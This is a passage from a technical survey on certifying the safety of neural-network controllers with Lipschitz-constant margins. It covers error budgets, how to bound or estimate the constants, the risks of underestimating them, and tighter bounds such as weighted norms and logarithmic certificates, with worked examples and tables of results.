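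If the model and the real system both have the constants of the running example, the shortfall under the fallback policy can change by up to 4.2 per unit of state, twice the composition constant. A shortfall measured at grid points with ε = 0.05 could therefore be up to 0.21 larger at a state in between. That would more than double the whole error budget, so a direct bound on their difference is worth finding if one can be derived from the physics.

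Simulating the model numerically also contributes to w. Tan and colleagues note that a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical solver for differential equations, has an error proportional to T⁵ over one step. Halving T makes this error 32 times smaller, so it is usually minor.

### Training certificates to tolerate errors

In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train the safety value to leave room for errors. Their certificates prove that a system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region, so the value has to improve by at least r on every step. They show that if the next state is off by up to δ, the value still improves by at least r − L_V δ. The certificate therefore still holds for any error below r/L_V, and a smaller L_V allows larger errors. L_V δ is the model-error term in the budget, with δ in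 place of w.

They compared three training methods with a baseline that ignores errors. One method penalises the network when the bound on its Lipschitz constant exceeds a cap, and another adds L_V δ to the improvement that training demands. The third, adversarial training, searches for the worst next state within δ and trains on that. A neural-network verifier then found the largest error for which each certificate provably holds:

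| Training method | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Capped Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |
| Lipschitz margin in training | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |

The best pendulum certificate tolerates errors 5.6 times as large as the baseline does. The paper's abstract gives 4.6 times, which is the increase over the baseline rather than the ratio. For the docking task, in which one spacecraft approaches another in two dimensions, the ratio is 1.8.

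The verifier certified tolerance to much larger errors than the Lipschitz formula would. For the pendulum, r was 0.005 and the Lipschitz constant was capped at 3 in the Euclidean norm, or about 4.2 in the norm the experiments used for errors. With these values, the formula guarantees tolerance only to errors up to about 0.0012, a seventh of what the verifier proved. For docking, the formula gives 0.005, less than a third of the verified figure. The formula also assumes that the value has no jumps, but the experiments assigned fixed values to goal and unsafe states, so the value can jump at the edges of those regions.

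Simulations from 10,000 starting states used errors chosen at each step to do as much damage as possible. With pendulum errors of up to 0.01, the baseline succeeded in 39 percent of runs, the capped network in 70 percent and the adversarially trained network in 89 percent. The adversarially trained network did worse when the errors were larger than those it was trained on. With docking errors of up to 0.05, it succeeded in 17 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent for the baseline and 83 percent for the capped network. Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures for any method on either task, so random testing would have missed these weaknesses.

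Wang, Wu and Singh list errors in observations and in the controller's output as future work. The error budget offers a way to include them, because over one step their only effect is to displace the next state. A certificate that tolerates a displacement of δ also tolerates these errors if

L_u L_π (e_x + Mτ) + L_u e_u + w ≤ δ.

For the errors in the running example, the left-hand side is 0.057, and more than 80 percent of it comes from measurement and actuation.

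## Where do the constants come from, and what if they are too low?

The one-step test proves invariance only if each Lipschitz constant in the margin is at least as large as the true one. If a constant is too low, every check can pass even though the system can leave S. Overestimating a constant is less serious, but it makes the margin too large, so the test needs more checks or rejects a safe set.

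Engineers know every weight of the networks that represent V and π, so they can calculate bounds on L_V and L_π. For L_x and L_u, they may have physical equations or only recorded transitions.

### The value and the policy

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and activation functions, which act on each neuron separately. The usual activation functions have slopes of at most 1, so the product of the linear layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

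A small example from Badings and colleagues has two inputs and computes

max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Suppose we measure a change as the sum of the coordinate changes. The first layer has constant 5, because raising x₁ by 1 changes the inputs of the two neurons by 4 and 1. The second layer has constant 2, the larger of its two weights, so the product is 10.

The true constant is 4. Each neuron either is active or outputs 0, which makes four combinations, and the network is steepest when only the first neuron is active. The product is too high because it multiplies the whole change of 5 by the second neuron's weight of 2, although most of that change passes through the first neuron, whose weight is 1.

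Going through all the combinations gives the exact constant, but their number doubles with every neuron. The policy networks in Badings and colleagues' experiments have 384 hidden neurons, which makes about 10¹¹⁵ combinations. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two linear layers, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

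Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor close to the number of inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), guaranteeing an approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends hardness results to networks that can represent only convex functions. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves hardness for deep networks with a single input and for controllers that solve a small optimisation problem at each state.

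These results concern the worst case, so a particular small network may still be easy. But in general, certificates have to rely on upper bounds such as the product, or on tighter ones that take more work. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its matrix. Scaman and Virmaux compute it with the power method, which approaches this value from below, so stopping early can make the product slightly too low to be an upper bound. The sum norm avoids this problem because there the constant is the largest column sum of absolute weights.

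### The dynamics, from a physical model

For a smooth function on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of its derivative anywhere in the region. The pendulum that Berkenkamp and colleagues used is an example. Let ψ be its angle from upright and ω its angular velocity. Then ψ̇ = ω and

ω̇ = (g/l) sin ψ − (λ/(ml²)) ω + u/(ml²),

where l is the length, m the mass, λ the friction coefficient, g the gravitational acceleration and u the torque. The slope of sin ψ never exceeds 1, so ω̇ changes by at most g/l per radian. With a length of 1 metre, a mass of 1 kilogram and little friction, the continuous-time constants in the sum norm are a = 9.81 for the state and b = 1 for the input. Grönwall's formulas then give L_x = 1.103 and L_u = 0.0105 for an update period of 0.01 seconds.

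If the pendulum's length is uncertain by 10 percent, the certificate has to use the shortest length in that range, which raises L_x to 1.115 and L_u to 0.0130.

The derivative at a single state can be too low to serve as a Lipschitz constant for a whole region. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, study railway substations that feed the same overhead line and must regain synchrony after a fault. They train a Lyapunov function V and check at grid points that its rate of change V̇ lies below −L_V(1 + L_f)h, where h is the covering radius and L_V and L_f are Lipschitz constants for V and the dynamics. They set L_f to the norm of the derivative at the equilibrium and L_V to the steepest slope of V at any grid point. Both constants can be too low, since the slopes may be steeper elsewhere. In their model, for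 example, the power flowing between two substations varies with the cosine of an angle, and the slope of a cosine is zero at 0 degrees but has magnitude 1 at 90 degrees.

The formula L_V(1 + L_f) can give too low a constant even when L_V and L_f are exact. V̇ is the slope of V multiplied by the speed of the state, so how fast V̇ varies depends partly on how fast the slope of V changes, which L_V does not limit. If V = 0.1 sin(10x) and the state moves at a constant speed of 1, the formula gives a constant of 1, but V̇ = cos(10x) has slopes of up to 10. The paper's theorem assumes that the formula bounds the variation of V̇ and does not prove it.

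The method finished in 39 minutes on a system of five substations, while a neural method with a formal verifier had not converged after more than 13 hours. But this compares an estimate with an attempted proof, so it doesn't show how long a valid Lipschitz certificate would take. The team also tested six faults on a real-time simulator, and the substations resynchronised every time, which is evidence for the computed region, but only from six starting states.

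### Estimates from data

Without equations, engineers can estimate a constant from pairs of states p and q by computing the slope

‖F(p) − F(q)‖ / ‖p − q‖.

By definition, no pair of points has a slope above the true Lipschitz constant, so the largest slope in any finite sample is a lower bound on the constant. The certificate needs an upper bound.

The car's stopping distance, v²/10 for speeds up to 20 m/s, has a true Lipschitz constant of 4. The largest slope among 100 random pairs of speeds is typically about 3.76, or 6 percent too low. This is an easy case, with one variable and a slope that changes gradually. In the earlier spike example, none of the eleven checked states is on the spike. They all move to 0, so every slope between them is 0, and the estimated margin is also 0.

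Scaman and Virmaux compared several estimates for a ten-layer network with two inputs. A fine grid search, which is nearly exact with so few inputs, found a maximum slope of 17.1. The largest slope on the training data was 10.04, which is 41 percent lower, and a random search method called simulated annealing found only 5.77. The product of the layer constants was 19,248, a valid bound but more than a thousand times too high, which explains the appeal of sampling.

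Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating the constant of the closed-loop map by sampling pairs of states. They acknowledge that this gives a lower bound, but their theorem requires an upper bound. In their numerical example, they estimate the constant at 1.4325 and use it to certify the set. The algorithm's "success" is therefore conditional on the estimate, however many states it checks. They could have computed an upper bound in this example, because the system's equations are known and the policy is a network with ten hidden neurons and an output clipped to the allowed range. They mention combining a constant for the policy with the dynamics as an alternative to sampling.

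More careful sampling improves the estimate but doesn't turn it into a bound. *Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (2025) uses only pairs of samples that lie close together, because distant pairs average out steep sections. Its estimate converges to the true constant only as the distance shrinks to zero and the number of samples grows to infinity. On a real machine, measurement noise limits how close the pairs can usefully be. If each measured next state can be off by 0.001, the slope between two states 0.01 apart can be off by 0.2 in either direction, and this error grows as the pairs get closer.

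Another method extrapolates beyond the largest slope in the sample. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how to record the largest slope in each of many batches, fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and take the distribution's upper end as the constant. This can correct a gradual shortfall like that of the stopping distance, but it can't account for a rare spike that no batch contains.

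*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) needs fewer estimates because it builds its certificate from functions chosen in advance. The Lipschitz constants of these functions can be derived with calculus, so only the constant of the dynamics has to come from data or an assumption.

### How underestimates compound

The composition constant multiplies its ingredients, so their errors multiply too. In the running example it is 1 × (1.2 + 1 × 0.9) = 2.1. If each of the four constants is 10 percent too low, the result is

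0.9 × (1.08 + 0.9 × 0.81) ≈ 1.63,

which is about 22 percent too low. Larger errors compound in the same way:

| Error in each constant | Composition constant | Error in the composition constant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.10 | none |
| 10% too low | 1.63 | 22% too low |
| 20% too low | 1.23 | 41% too low |
| 30% too low | 0.90 | 57% too low |
| 41% too low | 0.60 | 72% too low |

The last row uses the error of the training-data estimate for the ten-layer network.

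The running example is safe anyway, so a margin that is too small does no harm there. In the spike example, the system leaves the set. Its separate constants give a composition constant of 17, which fails the test because the limit is 10. If each of the four constants is 17 percent too low, the composition constant drops to 9.8 and the test wrongly certifies the set.

Replaying a recorded trajectory is even more sensitive, because its error bound includes a factor of L_x for every step. If the true L_x is 1.1, the starting error can grow by a factor of 4.2 over 15 steps. With an estimate of 0.99, 10 percent too low, the same error appears to shrink to 0.86 times its original size.

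### Learned dynamics

If the dynamics model is a neural network trained on data, its weights give upper bounds on the network's Lipschitz constants, but the real system may be much steeper. Suppose the model is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, while the real system adds a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x). The two never differ by more than 0.01, yet the real L_x is 11.2 instead of 1.2.

A certificate can still use the model's constants if it includes a uniform error bound, the term w in the error budget. Here w = 0.01, and with ε = 0.05 the required margin is 2.1 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.115. The steepness of the ripple doesn't matter, because w already covers its full height. Alternatively, engineers can start the real system at every checked state and measure where it goes. This requires no model, but it does require the real system's constants, which raise the margin to 12.1 × 0.05 = 0.605. Using the model's constants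 without w is not valid in either case.

Finding w from data also requires a Lipschitz constant for the real system. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the model's error everywhere by adding the measurement noise, the error at a data point and (K + γ)r, where K is the real system's Lipschitz constant, γ is the network's and r is the distance that the data point has to cover. If K is underestimated, the error bound may be too low as well.

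*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the mismatch between a learned model and the real system as difficult to quantify. It calls Lipschitz continuity the central assumption behind guarantees that extend from samples to every point in a region. A function that has a Lipschitz constant near each point of a closed and bounded region also has one for the whole region, but this doesn't give its value. The survey considers methods that provide these guarantees mainly suited to simulators, where restarting the system many times is practical. A certificate based on simulator data covers the simulator, so w must still account for the difference between the simulator and the real machine.

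### A probabilistic error bound

The Gaussian process that Berkenkamp and colleagues use supplies a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ at every state and input. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ βσ(x, u)

for all states and inputs at once, and throughout the learning process. This is a uniform error bound whose size varies from place to place. For their theory they use

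β = B + 4s √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s measures the noise and γₙ measures how much n observations can reveal about the unknown part of the dynamics. B is an upper bound on the size and roughness of that unknown part. An engineer has to supply B without being able to read it off the data, much like a Lipschitz constant.

Their experiment used β = 2 instead. For one Gaussian error, two standard deviations cover about 95 percent of cases. With a thousand grid points, some intervals may well miss the true value, and one miss can be enough to invalidate the certificate. Splitting a total failure probability of 5 percent equally among the points would require about 4.1 standard deviations for a thousand points and 5.5 for a million. For a fixed set of data, these wider intervals would contain the true values at all grid points with at least 95 percent probability, and the Lipschitz margin would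 cover the states in between. This still assumes that the Gaussian process describes the unknown dynamics correctly.

The one successful learning run can't show that the narrower intervals held everywhere.

### Relying less on the estimates

A common precaution is to multiply an estimate by a safety factor. Doubling the composition constant in the running example compensates for four constants that are each up to 25 percent too low. It also halves the largest ε that passes, so a grid with six state variables needs 64 times as many checks. A safety factor helps only if the estimate is already roughly right, since doubling the spike's estimated slope of 0 still gives 0.

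Known physics gives a true upper bound if the equations and parameter ranges are right. The bound can fail when the machine does something the equations leave out, such as hitting a mechanical stop, where the velocity can change almost instantly.

Restricting the region can make the constants smaller and easier to justify. Limiting the car to 10 m/s lowers the Lipschitz constant of its stopping distance from 4 to 2. The certificate then doesn't cover higher speeds, so the task controller must not exceed the limit. Sampling a smaller region more densely also improves an estimate of a constant, but the estimate is still a lower bound on the true value.

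If no proven bound is available, the certificate can state the constant as an assumption. The theorem is then conditional on that assumption, and others can judge whether it is plausible. It also helps to report how large the true constant could be with the certificate still valid. In the running example with ε = 0.05, the smallest next value is 0.7, so the certificate holds for any composition constant up to 0.7/0.05 = 14, nearly seven times the calculated 2.1. A grid ten times finer raises this limit to 140, so checking more states can also protect against a constant that is too low.

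Sampled slopes can refute such an assumption, but no number of them can prove it. If a certificate assumes that L_x is at most 1.2, a single pair of transitions with the same input and a slope of 1.5 shows that the bound is too low, unless measurement noise can explain the difference.

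## How much is lost by multiplying worst cases, and what can be won back?

The composition constant can be far larger than the true rate at which the next value changes. In the running example, the constant is 2.1 and the true rate is 0.3. This sevenfold overestimate makes the largest ε that passes seven times smaller, which requires seven times as many checks with one state variable and about 118,000 times as many with six. The remedy depends on the source of the overestimate.

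### Effects that cancel

In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.9x, the composition constant is seven times too large because it is built from absolute values. To account for the signs, we have to bound the closed-loop map F as a whole.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, illustrate the loss with a stable linear system in continuous time:

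ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The aim is to find boxes, |x₁| ≤ ξ₁ and |x₂| ≤ ξ₂, that the system never leaves. A simple approach uses only the range of inputs that the policy can produce somewhere in the box. In the middle of the top edge, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = ξ₂, the policy applies −3ξ₂, which pushes the state back into the box. In the middle of the bottom edge it applies +3ξ₂. The simple approach has to allow for that input at the top edge too, where it could make x₂ rise, so it certifies no box of any size. Jafarpour and colleagues say that this approach treats the controller as an adversary.

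Analysing each edge separately works better. On the top edge, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 3x₁ − 5ξ₂. Bounding x₁ and −3x₁ separately gives at most 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, so the edge passes if the box is at most 1.25 times as wide as it is tall. Combining them into −2x₁ first gives at most 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, which allows a width of up to 2.5 times the height. (Either way, the side edges require a width of at least half the height.)

For a neural-network policy, we can combine the effects by bounding the derivative of F. By the chain rule,

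F′(x) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u) π′(x),

where each term is a matrix if there are several variables. A computer can enclose every entry in an interval that holds throughout a small cell of states, add the intervals with their signs, and take the norm only at the end. Suppose the slope of a policy for the running example varies between −1 and −0.6 within a cell. The slope of F then lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so 0.6 is a valid constant for that cell. Adding the separate constants would give 1.2 + 1 = 2.2.

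Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, computes such intervals for networks with smooth activation functions. The method first passes the cell's range of states through the network to find the range of each neuron's input. For softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU function max(0, z), the slope rises with the input, so the slopes at the two ends of the range bound every slope in between. Multiplying these slope intervals by the weight matrices, layer by layer, gives an interval for every entry of π′. If the dynamics multiply the input by a fixed matrix, merging that matrix with the last layer's weights tightens the intervals further.

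Large cells give wide intervals, so Davydov splits any cell for which the bound is inconclusive. As the cells shrink, the intervals approach the exact derivative. In the paper's experiment, training produced a controller for an inverted pendulum and a proof that nearby trajectories converge. Training started with 16 × 16 cells and enlarged the region whenever every cell passed. After 20,000 rounds, the proof covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The motor could exert up to four times the largest torque that gravity can exert on the pendulum.

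A ReLU policy is linear within each of finitely many regions, so for a linear system the derivative of F takes only finitely many values. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses the norm of the combined closed-loop matrix in each region. The largest of these norms is the exact Lipschitz constant of F, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

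### Worst cases at different states

Each constant is the slope of one function at its steepest point, and these points may lie far apart. Suppose we replace the value in the running example with V = 1 − x², which marks the same states as safe. Its slope reaches 2 at the ends of S, so L_V = 2 and the composition constant is 2 × 2.1 = 4.2. But the fallback policy takes every state in S to within 0.3 of the centre, where the slope of V is at most 0.6. Using 0.6 for L_V lowers the composition constant to 1.26. Using the true slope of F as well lowers it to 0.18, which is the exact constant of V(F(x)) = 1 − 0.09x². Multiplying the separate worst cases therefore overstated the constant by a factor of about 23.

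If we don't know in advance where the next states will land, we can use the global constants to get a first estimate. With ε = 0.05, the next states from the ball around x = 1 lie within 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.105 of F(1) = 0.3. The slope of V there is at most 0.81, so the constant for this ball is 0.81 × 2.1 ≈ 1.7 instead of 4.2. With ε = 1/3, we only know that the next states lie between −0.4 and 1, where V can be as steep as anywhere in S, so the constant stays at 4.2. Local constants therefore help most once the grid is fairly fine.

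The test also loses less when V rises at an even rate from the edge of S than when V is steep in some places and flat in others. At any state y in S, V(y) is at most L_V times the distance from y to the edge, so V(y)/L_V is a lower bound on that distance. The bound is exact if V is the distance itself. With V = 1 − x², the bound at x = 0.3 is 0.91/2 = 0.455, while the true distance is 0.7. The original value, 1 − |x|, gives exactly 0.7.

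Finding local constants for a neural network takes more work. In a small region, many ReLU neurons are always active, with slope 1, or always inactive, with slope 0. Only the remaining neurons need the full range of slopes from 0 to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates these ranges layer by layer and solves a small optimisation problem for each layer. The result is a proven upper bound, and for very small regions it approaches the norm of the derivative at the centre, which is a lower limit on any valid bound.

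Numerical solvers sometimes return a solution that violates the required inequality. The algorithm checks for this and, if necessary, switches to a closed-form solution that is always valid. A certificate needs this safeguard because an invalid solution could make the constant too low.

In tests on random networks, the most accurate version of Xu and Sivaranjani's method gave bounds at least as tight as those from a standard method that optimises over the whole network at once. For networks with 30 to 70 layers, the standard method exceeded a one-hour limit unless the researchers split the network into pieces. Policy and safety-value networks are usually much shallower, so the gain in speed matters less for them than the use of local information. The bounds hold in the Euclidean norm.

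### Loose bounds on the constants

Even if all the worst cases coincide, the bounds on the individual constants may be too high. If each of the four bounds in the running example were twice the true constant, the composition constant would be

2 × (2.4 + 2 × 1.8) = 12

instead of 2.1. The term with L_x quadruples, and the term with L_u and L_π grows eightfold because it contains three of the constants. With six state variables, the grid would need about 35,000 times as many checks.

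The bounds on L_V and L_π usually leave the most room for improvement if they are products of layer constants. For the small network of Badings and colleagues,

max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, x₂ − x₁),

the product is 5 × 2 = 10, while the true constant is 4.

They reduce the product with *weighted norms*, which count a change in each neuron in proportion to its effect on the output. Here the first neuron gets weight ½ and the second gets 1. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the two neurons' inputs by 4 and 1, which now counts as 4 × ½ + 1 = 3 instead of 5. The second layer's constant is still 2, so the product falls to 6.

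For deeper networks, their algorithm works backwards from the output to find the weights, and they prove that no other weights give a smaller product. Multiplying the absolute network weights along each path from an input to the output, then adding up the products, gives a sum for that input. The bound is the largest of these sums. In the example, x₁ contributes 4 × 1 through the first neuron and 1 × 2 through the second, for a total of 6.

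This sum still ignores signs. Raising x₁ raises the input of the first neuron and lowers that of the second, so the two contributions oppose each other. Badings and colleagues recover some of this cancellation by writing the ReLU function as an average:

max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|.

For the part with z, the two layers merge into a single linear function in which terms of opposite sign partly cancel, so x₁ contributes 4 − 2 = 2. For the part with |z|, the bound remains 6. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, the true constant. Averaging without weighted norms gives 6, the average of 2 and 10. In larger networks the combined bound can still exceed the true constant, and each extra hidden layer doubles the number of terms in the average. With the three hidden layers in their experiments, the average has eight terms.

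The calculation takes 0.2 seconds, or 0.0002 seconds once the program has been compiled. LipBaB, an algorithm that improves its bound as it runs, took half a second to produce a first bound that was on average 40 percent higher, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. Speed matters because training changes the networks, so the program has to recalculate the constants several times before it finds a valid certificate.

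### Certificates for high probabilities

Badings and colleagues study systems with random disturbances, where a certificate can guarantee only a probability of success. They want to prove that, from every starting state, the system has a probability of at least ρ of reaching a target without entering an unsafe region.

The certificate uses a non-negative function R that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the target, R must fall on average at every step. A non-negative quantity that starts at or below 1 and never rises on average has a chance of at most 1 − ρ of ever reaching 1/(1 − ρ), so the system has at most that chance of becoming unsafe before it reaches the target.

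High probabilities make R steep. For ρ = 99.9999 percent, R has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If these are one unit apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent G = log R, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

R must still fall on average, so they check the logarithm of the average of e^G. Let K be the composition constant for G and τ the cell size. The next value of R from any state in a cell is at most e^{Kτ} times the next value from the checked state. The margin is therefore proportional to R and small where R is small, as if R had a local Lipschitz constant.

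In one of the paper's examples, ρ is 99.99 percent and G is 5 at the checked state, so R is about 148. With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, the average next value of R has to be below 145.5, a fall of 2 percent. (The paper assigns the constant 20 to R, but its figures are correct only if the constant belongs to G.) A single constant for R would have to be 200,000, because R can be as large as 10,000. That constant would require R to fall by 200 from 148, which is impossible because R cannot be negative. To relax the requirement to 145.5, the cells would have to be about 68 times smaller in every dimension.

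Žikelić and colleagues also benefit from expressing the fall in relative terms. They show that a certificate of the older type guarantees an average fall of a fixed percentage. This lets them tighten the bound on the probability of failure by multiplying the old bound by an exponentially decaying factor, without changing the certificate.

Badings and colleagues tested the logarithm and the tighter network constants separately and together on four problems with two state variables. The table shows the highest probability they could prove with each version. They ran each case ten times with a limit of 30 minutes and counted it as a failure if three or more runs did not finish.

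| Problem | Neither | Tighter constants | Logarithm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

They tested no target below 80 percent or above 99.9999 percent. The logarithm brought most of the gain, but only the combination could prove more than 99 percent for the harder layout. The combination was also faster, averaging 137 seconds for the pendulum at 99.9999 percent, compared with 218 for the logarithm alone.

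Problems with more state variables were harder. With three variables, the combined method proved 99.9999 percent for one system in under eight minutes, but only 99.99 percent for a planar robot. The other versions proved less than 80 percent for the robot. With four variables, the combined method proved 99.99 percent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

The initial policies in these tests were trained with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. On the two-variable problems, the team also tried policies trained without this penalty, using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The method could still prove 99.9999 percent in most cases, but no single choice of training settings worked reliably for every problem. The method also adjusts the policy while searching for a certificate, so the certified policy may differ from the initial one.

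### Comparing the next value with the present one

Certificates that require the value to rise at every step bound the next value and the current value separately, which gives a margin of L_V(L_F + 1)ε, where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of F. But both values depend on the same state and tend to change together, especially when the sampling period T is short and F(x) is close to x.

Let Δ(x) = V(F(x)) − V(x) be the gain in one step. For one state variable and a smooth V, its slope is

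Δ′(x) = V′(F(x)) [F′(x) − 1] + [V′(F(x)) − V′(x)].

Both terms shrink with T. Under a policy with constant L_π, F′(x) differs from 1 by at most about (a + bL_π)T, where a and b are the continuous-time constants for the state and the input. For Euler's method, Abbaszadeh similarly found that the constant of the nonlinear part of the step is exactly proportional to T. The second term compares the slope of V at two states that are at most MT apart, where M is the system's top speed. If the slope of V has Lipschitz constant L_V′, the constant of the gain is at most about

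[L_V (a + bL_π) + L_V′ M] T.

The same argument works with several variables. Bounding the two values separately gives L_V(L_F + 1), which approaches 2L_V as T shrinks.

The table shows how much this matters in the running example with V = 1 − x². Both methods use the exact slope of F, and the last two columns give the largest ε for which a check at x = 0.5 proves that the value does not fall.

| Sampling period | Constant, bounded separately | Constant of the gain | Largest ε, bounded separately | Largest ε, using the gain |
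|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 s | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.0080 | 0.125 |
| 0.001 s | 4.0 | 0.025 | 0.00080 | 0.125 |

The gain in a single step also shrinks roughly in proportion to T. With separate bounds, the margin stays almost the same for a given ε, so the grid has to become finer. Bounding the gain directly makes the margin shrink along with the gain.

This can also help prove invariance. V(x) is at least 0 in S, so V(F(x)) is at least the gain Δ(x). A check at xᵢ can therefore also pass if Δ(xᵢ) is at least ε times the Lipschitz constant of Δ. At x = 1 with T = 0.001, this test allows an ε of 0.5, while the ordinary test allows only 0.0064, even with the exact Lipschitz constant of V(F(x)). At x = 0 the gain is zero, but the ordinary test passes easily. The certificate can use whichever test passes at each checked state.

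The test on the gain can certify the braking car, which fails the ordinary test on every grid. Full braking keeps the car's value constant, so Δ is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is also 0. The required margin is then 0, and every check passes. This works only because the two changes cancel exactly in the car's equations. The general formula above would give a positive margin, and the car would fail again.

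The advantage disappears where V has a kink. Take V = 1 − |x| and a map that moves every state 0.001 to the left. From x = 0, the value falls by 0.001, and from x = 0.001 it rises by 0.001. The gain changes by 0.002 over a distance of 0.001, a slope of 2, which is the largest the separate bounds allow. A shorter step gives the same slope over a shorter distance. ReLU networks can have kinks throughout S. Smooth activation functions avoid them, but if the slope of V changes rapidly, L_V′ is large and the method helps only when the sampling period is very short.

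### Fewer checks deep inside the set

Checks can be unevenly spaced. A check at xᵢ covers every state within a distance V(F(xᵢ))/K of xᵢ, where K is the composition constant, so it covers a larger ball when the next value is higher. When Badings and colleagues split a cell after a failed check, they use the result to estimate how small the new cells need to be. They reduce some of these estimates by a fifth because neighbouring states may need smaller cells. Cells that have passed need no further checks.

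Mulagaleti and Del Prete choose the spacing before running the checks. They divide S into layers according to V and calculate a covering radius for each layer. At every sample x̄, they check that

V(F(x̄)) ≥ (1 − α)V(x̄) + δ,

where α is the fraction of the value that the system may lose in one step and δ is a reserve. From this they want to prove the weaker condition V(F(x)) ≥ (1 − ᾱ)V(x) at every state, with ᾱ between α and 1. For ᾱ = 1, this is invariance.

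Consider a layer in which V is at least γ. Let x be any state in it, and x̄ a sample in the same layer at most ε away. The next values at x and x̄ differ by at most L_V L_F ε, so

V(F(x)) ≥ (1 − α)V(x̄) + δ − L_V L_F ε.

The value that x must reach, (1 − ᾱ)V(x), is at most (1 − ᾱ)(V(x̄) + L_V ε). Subtracting gives

V(F(x)) − (1 − ᾱ)V(x) ≥ (ᾱ − α)V(x̄) + δ − [L_V L_F + (1 − ᾱ)L_V] ε.

Since V(x̄) is at least γ, the right-hand side cannot be negative if

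ε ≤ (δ + (ᾱ − α)γ) / (L_V L_F + (1 − ᾱ)L_V).

The paper uses h = −V, so |γ| and L_h appear there in place of γ and L_V. The numerator is the amount by which the check at the sample is guaranteed to exceed the condition to be proved. The denominator is the rate at which this surplus can shrink with distance from the sample. Deep inside S, γ is large, so the surplus is large and the samples can be farther apart.

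Their example is an oscillator with two state variables that has to stay in a ring-shaped region, away from both the origin and an outer limit. They use L_F = 1.4325, which is only an estimate from sampled pairs, along with L_V = 1.6854, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. The highest value in S is 1.003. For invariance, the radius is

- 0.01 / 2.414 ≈ 0.004 at the boundary;
- (0.01 + 0.8 × 1.003) / 2.414 ≈ 0.34 at the deepest level.

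With two variables, an area at the boundary needs about 6,600 times as many samples as an equal area at the deepest level.

They report sample counts for three values of ᾱ below 1:

| ᾱ | Samples with one radius | Samples with layers | Number of layers | Time with layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 | 5.7 s |

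Layers reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 19. They may not reduce the running time as much, because the program generates points in a larger region and discards those outside each layer. Mulagaleti and Del Prete say this is why more layers took longer, but they give no times for the version with one radius.

The method also allows random samples, but the guarantee then holds only with some level of confidence. If each layer has a failure probability of θ, the paper's formula gives a confidence of (1 − θ)^q for q layers. With θ = 0.05 and 32 layers, the confidence is only 19 percent, so θ has to be much smaller when there are many layers.

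Even with many layers, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the states near the boundary still need the finest spacing. With n variables, halving δ multiplies the number of checks by about 2ⁿ on a uniform grid and by about 2ⁿ⁻¹ with many thin layers. For six variables, these factors are about 64 and 32.

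## Can a certificate avoid multiplying the constants?

The composition constant is L_V times a bound on how fast the closed-loop map F changes. Some certificates avoid this product by dropping the value function and comparing sets of states, which leaves only a Lipschitz constant for F. Others drop Lipschitz constants and compute a bound on V(F(x)), treating it as a single function of x.

### Comparing sets instead of values

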